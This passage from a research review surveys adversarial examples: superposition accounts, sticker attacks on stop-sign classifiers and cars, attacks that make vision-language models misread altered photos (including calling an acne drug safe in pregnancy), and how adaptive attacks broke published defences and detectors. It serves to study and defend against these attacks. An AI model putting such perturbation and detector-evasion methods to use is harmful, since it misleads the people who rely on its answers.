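The evidence from real networks is weaker. Gorton and Lewis examined versions of ResNet18, a photograph classifier, that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths. Nobody can measure superposition in such a network directly, so they used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders as a proxy. The autoencoders reconstructed the values of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition, but a robust network's values might instead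 vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct however the network stores its features. Delisle and Tan found that one dominant direction can inflate an autoencoder's score, which is a reason not to rely on this proxy.

An attack that takes many small steps also raised the number of active autoencoder features in the network's last stage from 126 to 351, which fits the idea that attacks work by activating many interfering features. However, the fast gradient sign method raised the number only to 128, even though it also fools ordinary networks.

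Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change superposition in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness, so they cannot say how much of the fragility superposition causes. They still take seriously the possibility that it is the main cause.

The linear classifier of 3s and 7s that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked counts against that. It works directly on the pixels and has no hidden layer in which to pack features, yet directed changes fooled it almost every time. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) make the more careful claim that superposition is sufficient for fragility but not necessary. Their toy networks chose among up to 90 classes using a third as many units. Gradient attacks had a similarity of at least 0.92 to the best attack calculated from the overlaps between features,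 where 1 is a perfect match and random changes score 0. A close match was largely to be expected, because these networks are linear and the gradient of a linear network largely determines the best attack.

Their transfer result is more informative. The success rate of transferred attacks rose from 5% to 98% as the feature arrangements of separately trained networks became more similar. This complements the features account. The data determine which patterns occur together, those patterns shape how a network packs its features, and similar packing lets one attack work on several networks.

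### Errors, artefacts or real regularities

If a faint pattern helps to predict the label, it seems wrong to call a network's use of it a mistake. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that researchers have too quickly divided such patterns into noise and real signal. The patterns could also be artefacts, which are regular, predictable products of how a system processes its input.

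Lens flare in a photograph is an artefact. The bright discs show where the light is coming from, but they were not in the scene. Buckner gives a personal example. When he lived in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest on his cycling route reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape spreading across his field of vision. The aura was a perfect sign that he was in that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a feature of the forest.

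But a pattern that people can't see isn't necessarily an artefact. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people. A biologist who dismissed those contrasts might never understand the birds' mating displays. Buckner speculates that networks that predict the shapes of proteins may succeed by using such patterns, spread across a whole molecule and beyond human comprehension.

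Whether a pattern is an artefact or a real regularity matters more for some uses than for others. An artefact may work just as well for predicting labels on similar pictures, but a scientist designing a drug needs to know what would happen if she changed something. Buckner therefore proposes intervention as one test. Taking migraine medicine would have removed the aura without changing anything in the forest. If changing a supposed pattern in a protein altered how the protein folded, that would be strong evidence that the pattern was real.

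He also suggests checking whether very different methods find the same pattern. The transfer of adversarial examples between network designs is a weak check of this kind, because those networks usually learn from similar pictures, with similar losses and the same gradient-based training. A pattern they share could as easily be an artefact as a discovery. In the relabelling experiment, the new network only predicted labels, so the result rules out pure noise but leaves both of Buckner's other possibilities open.

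### People under time pressure

Any claim that people can't see these patterns needs to be tested on people. Buckner describes a 2018 experiment in which Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures so that people who saw them only briefly often misjudged them. For example, people often mistook one altered picture of a cat for a dog. Human vision may therefore respond to some of the same patterns at first and correct itself when given more time.

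In 2019 Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone showed people images made to fool networks, many of which looked like nonsense, and asked them to choose the label a machine would give. The participants did better than chance on most of the images. This doesn't mean the images fooled them, since someone can see that a cloud looks like a dog without believing it is one. A slight resemblance is also enough to beat chance when there are few options. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks do capture how things look to people but cannot distinguish what something looks like from what it is.

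These experiments make it hard to maintain that only machines fail this way. They don't show that people are equally vulnerable, since nobody has shown that a change like the one to the panda image makes a person with plenty of time see a gibbon. The comparison also favors people, because an attacker can compute a network's gradient but not a human brain's. Researchers have to design changes using models and hope that they transfer to people, so a direct attack on human vision might succeed more often.

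### Whether opacity and fragility share a cause

Adversarial training was meant to fix fragility, but it also affects how readable a network is. An ordinary network's gradient usually looks like static when drawn as a picture. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Dimitris Tsipras and others in which the gradients of robust networks looked more meaningful to people.

The cat-and-dog classifier shows how this can happen. The average cat and the average dog differ by 2 in ear score but only 0.1 in texture score. Yet the accurate classifier's gradient points almost entirely towards texture, about 87 degrees away from the line between the two averages. For the classifier that uses only ears, the angle is about 3 degrees. Ilyas and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind for two bell-shaped classes. They conclude that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation of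 it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network.

Superposition would also link opacity to fragility. If features share units, researchers have trouble separating them, and attackers can easily exploit the interference between them. Gorton and Lewis point to earlier findings that adversarially trained networks have more units that match concepts people recognise. If this account is right, reducing superposition would help with both problems, but it would take a larger network to do the same work.

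So the two weaknesses probably share some causes, at least in image networks. But adversarial training may improve both even if they have no single underlying defect. It penalises a network for responding to changes that people consider small, which builds in a human standard of similarity, and that alone could make the network's gradients more readable.

Fixing either opacity or fragility does not reliably fix the other. Lowd and Meek's spam filters were readable but fragile, and a robust network's clearer gradient still doesn't reveal the rule it follows. Salvatore and colleagues found that even the most robust networks confidently assign vast numbers of images to classes where no person would put them. According to Communications of the ACM, Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen's team found that completely different images can lead to the same prediction, and that adversarially trained networks seem more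 prone to this than ordinary ones.

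## Whether fragility matters outside the laboratory

In most of the attacks described so far, researchers changed the numbers in a file and gave it directly to a network. People who cite such results often mix up three claims: that someone can fool a model in a laboratory, that someone can fool a system in everyday use, and that people are coming to harm as a result. The first is beyond dispute. The other two need separate evidence, because a camera, the rest of a vehicle or a sceptical reader may prevent a network's mistake from causing harm.

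### Stickers on a stop sign

An attacker in the street can change a road sign, but not every pixel that a car's camera records, and the change has to work from many distances and angles as the car approaches. A pattern as faint as the one added to the panda image would probably be lost, because a camera may not pick up changes that small.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, therefore searched for a single pattern that works across many views. They minimised

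λ‖M·δ‖ + P(δ) + average over i of L(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), y*).

Each xᵢ is a picture of the sign under different conditions, and y* is the wrong label the attacker wants. The mask M confines the pattern δ to chosen parts of the sign, Tᵢ turns and scales the pattern to fit the view in xᵢ, and P(δ) penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The researchers shaped some of the masks like graffiti, which drivers often see on signs and ignore.

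The researchers attacked two sign classifiers that they had built themselves. One, trained on US signs, was 91% accurate on unaltered images. The other, trained on German signs with US stop signs added, was 95.7% accurate. They photographed each altered stop sign from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60 degrees, but only from straight ahead beyond 20 feet. They also filmed from a car that started about 250 feet away and drove at up to 20 miles per hour, and they classified every tenth frame. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier labeled the stop sign as the speed limit they had chosen.

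| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Success from fixed positions | Success from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | US signs | 66.7% | not tested |
| Black and white stickers resembling abstract art | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers resembling abstract art | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

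Some of these attacks succeeded only narrowly. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, the US classifier gave the art-stickered sign a score of 0.37 for "Speed Limit 45" and 0.31 for "Stop". The researchers also had the weights of both classifiers and cropped every picture to the sign by hand. With looser, partly random crops, the art stickers produced the intended label only 70% of the time on the US classifier and 60% on the German one. But the US classifier still mislabeled the sign 90% of the time and the German one 100%, and any wrong label could be dangerous.

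### From a classifier to a car

A moving car needs a detector, which has to find the sign in a street scene before labeling it, because nobody crops the car's pictures by hand. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos from the sticker study. Both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

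Lu and colleagues suspected that the cropping had made the attack easier. The classifiers always received a 32-by-32-pixel sign that filled the picture, whereas a detector draws its box a little differently each time, so the pattern keeps moving within the box. Lu's team concluded that nobody had yet shown that a physical pattern could fool a detector. That was soon out of date, because by December 2017 Eykholt's team had extended their attack to the detector YOLO.

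A detector is only one part of a vehicle, which also tracks objects over time, plans a path and controls its speed. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) argues that researchers should measure outcomes for the whole system, such as collisions. It identifies limitations that kept earlier attacks from having much effect on those outcomes, and presents a new attack designed to account for the vehicle's other components.

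*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial sign-recognition system in real driving conditions, and claims to be the first success of this kind. The broadest test is *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), in which Wang, Xie and colleagues tried published attacks on four vehicle models from best-selling US brands. They aimed to make the cars miss stop signs and 25 mph signs, using patterns computed on public neural networks and relying on those patterns to transfer to the cars' systems.

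Researchers tested 30 combinations of sign, attack, public model and vehicle. In 28 the attack had no effect, but in the other two it worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Poor replication doesn't explain the difference, because the replicated attacks worked about as well as the originals, or better, on research models.

Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory explains much of the failure. Once one of these systems detects a sign, it remembers the sign's type and location until the car has passed it. To hide a sign, an attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. To make a false sign appear, it needs to succeed only once. If pₖ is the chance of success at moment k, and the moments are independent, the overall chances are

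hiding a real sign: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

adding a false sign: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Over ten independent moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each one has only a 35% chance of working at all ten. A false sign that fools the system 10% of the time at each moment has a 65% chance of fooling it at least once. Consecutive video frames are alike, so real moments are not independent and the gap would be smaller. Even so, when Wang and colleagues allowed for the system's memory, some attacks with reported success rates of about 50 to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even though the attacker knew the model's weights.

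So attackers can fool some commercial systems, but a success rate measured on a classifier is a poor predictor of whether an attack will work on a particular car. The low figure for commercial cars covers only attempts to hide signs, not attempts to plant false ones, which the same memory makes easier.

### Failure without an attacker

Objects can appear in strange positions without anyone having planned it, as when a car comes across an overturned bus. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested how well networks recognise familiar objects in such positions. It used 30 realistic computer models of things found on or near roads, such as a school bus and a traffic light, drawn against a plain background. When the objects were placed and rotated at random, Inception v3, the photograph classifier, recognised the median object in only 3.09% of poses. The artificial pictures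 and missing background can't account for most of these failures, because the network recognised 83% of ordinary views. Turning an object by 8 to 10 degrees from a pose the network got right could be enough to cause an error.

Two other classifiers trained on the same photographs each failed on more than 99% of the poses that Inception v3 got wrong, and a version of YOLO trained on different photographs failed on 75.5% of them. Training on difficult poses of these 30 objects did not help networks much with other objects of the same classes.

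The 3% figure does not estimate accuracy on a road, because the random poses include buses that are upside down or so far away that they fill only a small part of the picture. The network's confidence was also lower when it was wrong, typically 0.21, compared with 0.41 when it was right. A system could use that difference to flag some of these errors, but this would not have worked for the altered digits of Goodfellow and colleagues.

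An unusual view may already have contributed to a fatal crash. Alcorn and colleagues mention a Tesla on Autopilot that failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky and crashed into it, killing the driver. They say only that the view "might" have been unlike the car's training data, and we can't tell from one crash how much that mattered.

One reason for such failures is shortcut learning, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) examines across several areas of deep learning. A shortcut is a rule that works on the usual test pictures but fails when conditions change. Suppose that 95% of the cows in a collection of photographs stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A network that looks only at the ground will classify 95% of the training pictures correctly, and about 95% of the test pictures if they come from the same collection. But it will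 misclassify every cow on a beach as a camel.

Collecting more photographs in the same places would not remove this shortcut. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) makes the same point about data with similar backgrounds and notes that networks may also rely on texture. The objects in the pose experiment had no informative background, so a background shortcut can't fully explain the results. The networks may have learned what a bus looks like from the side or the front without learning much about its shape.

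Newer models do better, although not uniformly. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people and models on pictures of 51 objects, upright and rotated, with two names to choose from for each picture. With unlimited time, people chose the right name for 98.9% of the rotated objects. The best of five networks trained only for vision was right for 70.1%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

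The comparison was somewhat unfair to the networks, because the researchers had picked nearly half of the rotated pictures for having fooled another network, EfficientNet. On the rest, the best network scored 82% and people were still almost perfect. People who saw the pictures for only 40 or 150 milliseconds did much worse, scoring closer to the networks, but they made different mistakes.

Ollikka and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were considerably less accurate on rotated objects, but Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, almost as high as people. So at least one model could largely overcome this weakness by 2024. Companies have since replaced all three models.

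*RotBench* (2025) found a related failure in later models. It tested whether they could tell if a photograph had been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which people can usually see at a glance. The models reliably recognised upright pictures, and the stronger ones recognised upside-down pictures, but none, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could reliably tell a 90-degree turn from a 270-degree one. A model could fail and still recognise everything in the picture, because the test measures only whether it can identify the rotation. The test dates from August 2025, and newer models may pass it.

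### "So what?"

Gilmer and colleagues questioned in 2018 whether a real attacker would use carefully computed patterns. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in storms, so car makers already have to design for missing ones. A classifier that resists tiny changes but recognises fewer ordinary signs might make a car less safe.

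They then looked for a real product or service that someone would have reason to attack and could attack only with a change nobody would notice. They did not find a convincing one. Pirates streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers put up with it. At a guarded entrance with face recognition, an intruder has to fool both the camera and the guard. A good mask might do that, but glasses with a computed pattern fool only the camera.

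Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers do. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep network detects phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the network could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a few of the others closely and found tricks that security experts had known for decades.

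A contest in 2021 supported the same conclusion. Participants had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted its solution first, and the winners submitted theirs last. Academic papers usually measure the effort of an attack by the number of queries, which leaves out the attacker's time.

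The phishing data are good evidence that simple tricks cause trouble, but weaker evidence that attackers never use gradients. The researchers examined pages the detector was unsure about, so a phishing page that it confidently passed as harmless would not have been in the sample. Adversarial examples often produce such confident mistakes. Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

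Some specialists in physical attacks have come to share these doubts, including Eykholt, the first author of the stop-sign study. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt and Ahmed (2024) argue that researchers often test attacks under unrealistic assumptions, such as that the attacker can bypass any defence outside the model. In practice, they point out, the model is a small part of a larger system, and the rest of the system may stop an attack.

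The objection applies to a particular way of finding failures, but a network that simple tricks can fool is still fragile. A bank customer who loses money to a phishing site suffers the same loss whether or not the criminal used calculus to design the attack. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) concludes that unsophisticated attacks are more likely than adversarial examples and just as hard to defend against.

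### When people ask a model what a picture shows

Gilmer and colleagues could not find a case where the change had to escape notice, but more recent uses of AI may provide one. People now ask vision-language models whether a news photograph is genuine or which of two products to buy. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, published in May 2026 by Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues at ETH Zurich, argues that this makes adversarial examples a practical danger. It describes attacks in which a person sees one thing in a picture while the model answers as if it showed another. The model follows its rules and answers honestly, but about the wrong content. The user sees an ordinary picture and has little reason to doubt the answer.

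They tested six models: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3.6 Plus. They had no access to the models' weights, so they computed the changes on public models and relied on those changes transferring to the six. They used a standard method and, for most pictures, the usual budget of 8/255.

In one test, researchers altered eight photographs of well-known historical events, including the first moon landing and the attacks of September 11, and asked each model five times whether the event was real. In another, they altered photographs of ten public figures so that a model would mistake each person for each of the other nine, which produced 90 pictures.

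| Model | Called a real event fake | Named the person the attacker chose | Failed to name the real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemini (two versions) | 100% (3 Pro Image Preview) | 22.2% (3.1 Pro) | 84.4% (3.1 Pro) |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | declines to identify people | declines to identify people |
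| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | declines to identify people | declines to identify people |

The success rates of 22 to 100% in the paper's summary cover only two kinds of test. The low end comes from tests on public figures, where Gemini 3.1 Pro named the person the attacker had chosen in 22.2% of cases, and the high end comes from tests of whether altered pictures could get past content filters. A separate test on photographs of historical events, which is more relevant to misinformation, had success rates of 37.5 to 100%. The paper says every model except Claude was fooled most of the time in that test, but the rate it reports for Qwen is just under half.

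Other examples involved medicine and shopping. Roaccutane is an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. When the researchers altered a picture of it and asked whether the drug was safe to take during pregnancy, five of the six models answered yes in all five attempts. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the drug and gave a warning. In a shopping test, every model recommended a $440 watch over a $50 one. After the researchers altered the picture of the cheaper watch, every model recommended it instead.

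These attacks have limits that would matter in practice. Printed words interfere with them, so the drug picture needed a perturbation budget of 32/255, four times the usual one. Even at smaller budgets, an attentive person can sometimes see the changes. A model's long explanation may also reveal the attack. In one case, Grok warned that a common painkiller was unsafe in pregnancy, then named the acne drug it had mistaken the painkiller for.

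An altered picture can't make a model with access to current news announce that a living celebrity died today, because the news would contradict it. The wording of the question also matters. When the researchers asked about the text of an altered news article, the model read the headline and identified the right person.

Zhang and colleagues call their success rates a lower bound, since an attacker could try several versions of a picture in private and publish the one that works. That is reasonable for an attacker who can choose the picture. But the researchers chose suitable pictures and targets by hand, so the rates may be lower for someone who has to use a particular photograph.

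A liar also has easier options, such as forging a screenshot in which a chatbot calls a photograph fake. But a reader can expose that forgery by showing the chatbot the photograph herself. With an adversarial example, the chatbot itself would give her the false answer, so checking would make the lie more convincing. This case answers Gilmer and colleagues better than the stop sign does, because an attacker could simply put a bag over the sign, whereas the liar has no equally simple way to mislead a reader who checks.

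### Confirmed attacks

There are still few confirmed cases of someone using adversarial examples to do harm. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases that others had described as real-world attacks, most of them from a public catalogue called MITRE ATLAS. The paper counted an attack as real only if it happened outside academic research and the attacker meant to do harm. Many of the cases failed this test, often because academics had carried out the attacks, sometimes against systems in commercial use. Wang and colleagues' attacks on cars would fail it for the same reason.

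The situation had not clearly changed by May 2026. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on systems that detect intruders in network traffic, repeats an earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection. It adds that outsiders can't normally see such a system's weights or send it test queries. Despite their warnings, Zhang and colleagues described attacks like theirs as something that might start to appear "in the wild".

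A short list of confirmed attacks is only modest evidence that few have happened. A crashed car leads to an investigation, and a stolen password may lead to a complaint. But a shopper who buys the worse watch on a chatbot's advice has seen an ordinary picture and received a sensible-sounding answer, so she has no reason to report an attack, even if the watch disappoints her.

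## Defences and the attacks that tested them

If victims seldom notice an attack, companies need to protect their models before anyone complains. Researchers have published hundreds of papers on defending image classifiers. Some defences clean a picture before the network classifies it, some try to detect and reject altered pictures, and others train the network on attacks. Many also make the gradient useless to an attacker, on purpose or by accident. This is a big reason so many defences looked strong when their inventors tested them but failed soon afterwards.

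### Cleaning the input

A cleaning step tries to remove the attacker's change without altering the rest of the picture. Guo and colleagues tried five such steps, including JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, and image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from small patches of unattacked pictures. With the best steps, a network still classified more than 60% of photographs correctly under the strongest attack they used. Song and colleagues built PixelDefend, which replaces a picture with a similar one that a second network rates as more typical. They reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

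In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked both defences again. They reduced accuracy to 9% for PixelDefend. For the strongest of Guo's cleaning steps, they reduced it to zero while staying within the smallest perturbation limit his team had considered.

Their attack relied on the fact that a cleaning step has to leave an honest picture almost unchanged. The attacker runs the cleaning step as usual to get the network's output, but treats it as doing nothing when calculating the gradient. If g is the cleaning step and f the network, then

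gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at g(x).

The result is slightly wrong at each step of the attack, but over many steps it is good enough to find an adversarial example.

### Why a hidden gradient gives false security

Suppose the maker of the two-pixel network adds a step that rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth. The picture with pixels of 0.8 and 0.3 still scores 0.80. Changing a pixel by 0.01 now has no effect, because 0.81 rounds back to 0.8. Every gradient is zero, so the fast gradient sign method leaves the picture unchanged. A developer who tested only that attack would report that it never succeeds.

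But a picture with pixels of 0.5 and 0.6 scores 0.43, which is on the wrong side of one half, as it was before the rounding. The defence hides the gradient that leads to this failure but does not remove the failure. An attacker who ignores the rounding step recovers the old gradient, 0.38 and −0.38, and uses it to find the failure.

Buckman and colleagues proposed a similar defence, called thermometer encoding. With ten levels, it turns a brightness of 0.66 into the string 1111110000, which stays the same until the brightness crosses the next tenth. They reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 80% when the encoding was combined with adversarial training. Attacks by Athalye and colleagues reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training alone gave 47%, so adding the encoding made the network easier to fool.

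Random choices can also hide a gradient. Xie and colleagues resized each picture by a random amount and placed it at random within a larger frame. Their strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8%, and they ruled out a broader attack that covered all the random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws and reduced accuracy to zero.

An older defence, defensive distillation, trains a network on another network's scores. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, report that it cut the success rate of one attack from 95% to below 0.5% because it made the gradients about 10³⁰ times smaller. But the adversarial examples still existed, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* described attacks that succeeded on distilled networks every time.

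Developers can check their own results for signs of a hidden gradient. An attack that takes many small steps should do better than one that takes a single step, and an attacker who has the weights should do better than one who doesn't. With no limit on how much the picture can change, every attack should succeed, since the attacker can replace the whole picture. If a test breaks one of these rules, the attack probably isn't working properly. Thermometer encoding broke the second rule, because adversarial examples copied from another network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack, which used the weights, left it at 80%.

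Xiao and colleagues designed a defence that deliberately hides the gradient. It keeps only the largest values in each layer, one in ten in the strongest version, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can change which values are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and the gradient at one point does not predict the loss a short distance away. They reported 13.1% robust accuracy for this defence alone and 50.0% when it was combined with adversarial training.

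Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the picture at each of 100 steps, a total of two million gradients per picture. Accuracy fell to zero for the defence alone and to 0.16% when it was combined with adversarial training. The jumps had probably spoiled the training too, because a network can't learn to resist failures that its training attack doesn't find.

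### Detecting altered inputs

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them, even though detection looks easier than classification. A detector only has to recognise that someone has altered a picture, not work out what it originally showed.

Grosse and colleagues added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to a digit-recognition network and trained it to put altered digits there. The network caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker didn't know about the eleventh class. An attacker who did know treated that class as one more answer to avoid and succeeded every time. The typical change to a digit grew only from 2.05 to 2.26, measured by straight-line distance.

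When the detector is a separate network, the attacker can merge it with the classifier. Let Fⱼ be the classifier's score for class j, and let D be the detector's score, which is positive if the detector considers the picture altered. Carlini and Wagner defined the score of an extra class as

score for "altered" = (D + 1) × (largest Fⱼ).

Suppose the digit 7 has the largest score, 10. If D is 0.2, "altered" scores 12 and wins. If the attacker lowers D to −0.2, "altered" scores 8 and the merged network outputs 7. An ordinary gradient search on the merged network therefore fools the classifier and the detector together. This attack succeeded every time against a detector by Gong and colleagues.

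False alarms are a further problem. On CIFAR-10, detectors like these two could catch 70% of altered pictures only by flagging 40% of genuine ones. If one picture in a thousand were an attack, about one alarm in 570 would be for an actual attack.

Later detectors relied on subtler signs but had the same weakness. Roth and colleagues assumed that random noise changes a network's scores more for an altered picture than for a genuine one, and reported that their detector caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues picked a genuine picture of another class and changed the attacked picture until the network gave both nearly the same scores. One version of the detector then caught only 17% of attacks. After they refined the attack further, it caught none, so it flagged genuine pictures more often than altered ones.

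### The record of re-evaluation

All of these re-evaluations used adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Many of the defences had passed only tests that used standard attacks.

| Re-evaluation | Defences tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | Ten detectors from seven papers | Evaded all ten. Five gave no extra robustness, three gave slightly more, and two helped only on simple datasets |
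| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | Nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference | Seven relied on hidden gradients. The attacks defeated six completely and one partly. The other two held |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | Thirteen defences from three leading conferences | Circumvented all thirteen. Most were no better than an undefended network |

Developers improved their tests over these years. They used adaptive attacks on almost no defences in 2017, on a third in 2018 and on nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still broke the last group without inventing any new techniques. Developers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own, or had given the attack a goal that didn't match the error they were trying to cause.

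Some of the flaws were simple. One defence took the exponential of each score and then the logarithm of the result. Mathematically the two operations cancel out, but rounding errors made the gradient unreliable, and the defence failed once the researchers removed the step. Another defence made so many random choices that it misclassified a given unaltered picture 5 to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same picture until the network got it wrong.

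These counts don't measure how often defences fail in general. Athalye and colleagues left out two defences with mathematical guarantees and one that claimed to resist only attackers who lacked the model's weights. One of the seven they attacked was a measurement that its inventors hadn't proposed as a defence. Tramèr's team chose defences to illustrate different ideas, and doesn't claim that the ideas are worthless. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three papers, so the record depends heavily on a small group of people, but each team published its code, so anyone can check the results. The developers of twelve of the thirteen defences that Tramèr's team attacked acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the developers of the thirteenth didn't reply.

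### Training on attacks

The two ICLR defences that held both used adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small even after an attacker has altered each picture as harmfully as the budget allows:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

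Here θ stands for all the weights, and f_θ is the network with those weights. The inner maximum is the attacker's search, which Mądry and colleagues carry out with projected gradient descent. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered pictures. The weights change after every batch, so the attack has to start again each time. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that training with the usual ten attack steps takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary training.

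In the earlier cat-and-dog classifier, an attacker can shift the texture score far enough to swap the averages for cats and dogs, so relying on texture increases the worst-case loss. Adversarial training therefore reduces the weight on texture to about zero, which makes the classifier much harder to fool but less accurate on unaltered images.

Athalye and colleagues couldn't push either defence below its claimed accuracy, but Na and colleagues had claimed only about 15% accuracy on attacked pictures, at roughly half the usual budget. Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. A network trained to resist small changes to every pixel may still fail when an attacker changes a few pixels a lot. Zhang and colleagues still listed this limitation in 2026, along with poor scaling to large models and reduced accuracy on clean inputs.

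### Progress on one benchmark

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks progress on CIFAR-10 against attacks that can change each colour value by at most 8/255, the usual limit. It tests each network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and also records any lower accuracy found with other attacks. The copy from 2 April 2026 includes these entries.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
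|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Method of Mądry and colleagues (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry from 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best entry from 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), the leader | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by 22 points from the 2018 method to the best 2020 entry, but by only 8 points from then to 2024. The copy contains nothing from 2025 or 2026, so the leading result was nearly two years old. A stronger method could exist that nobody has submitted. The leading method's clean accuracy is only about one point below the ordinary network's, so on this dataset, making a network robust no longer reduces its clean accuracy much.

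Adaptive attacks have lowered scores even here. A network called MeanSparse scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack tailored to it reduced its score to 73.10%. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when researchers added adversarial examples made on the network it was based on.

### How far more computing power would go

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether larger networks and more data would finish the job. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial pictures each, and fitted the resulting losses to formulas. For artificial pictures of perfect quality, the formula is

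L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. More weights reduce the first term and more pictures reduce the second. The last term, E, stays however much computing power anyone buys. In their estimate, it limits robust accuracy to about 90%.

That is also roughly how well people did on the attacked pictures. Training a network to match them would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 specialised chips. This is up to a billion times the computation used to train the leading network, which took a little over 10²¹ operations. The estimate extrapolates very far from networks that all had the same basic design, and the researchers say that better training methods could reduce the computation needed.

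Their estimate that about one attacked picture in ten no longer fits its label comes from a small study, which also suggests a reason for the limit. Three people and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 test pictures, out of 10,000, that the best network got wrong under attack. The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label or if one person did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 pictures no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else.

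This weakens the case for calling a score of 74% a failure, but it doesn't close the gap between the network and people.

| Pictures counted | Best network | People, on average |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 73.71% | 90.46% |
| Without the 727 invalid pictures | 79.49% | 96.46% |

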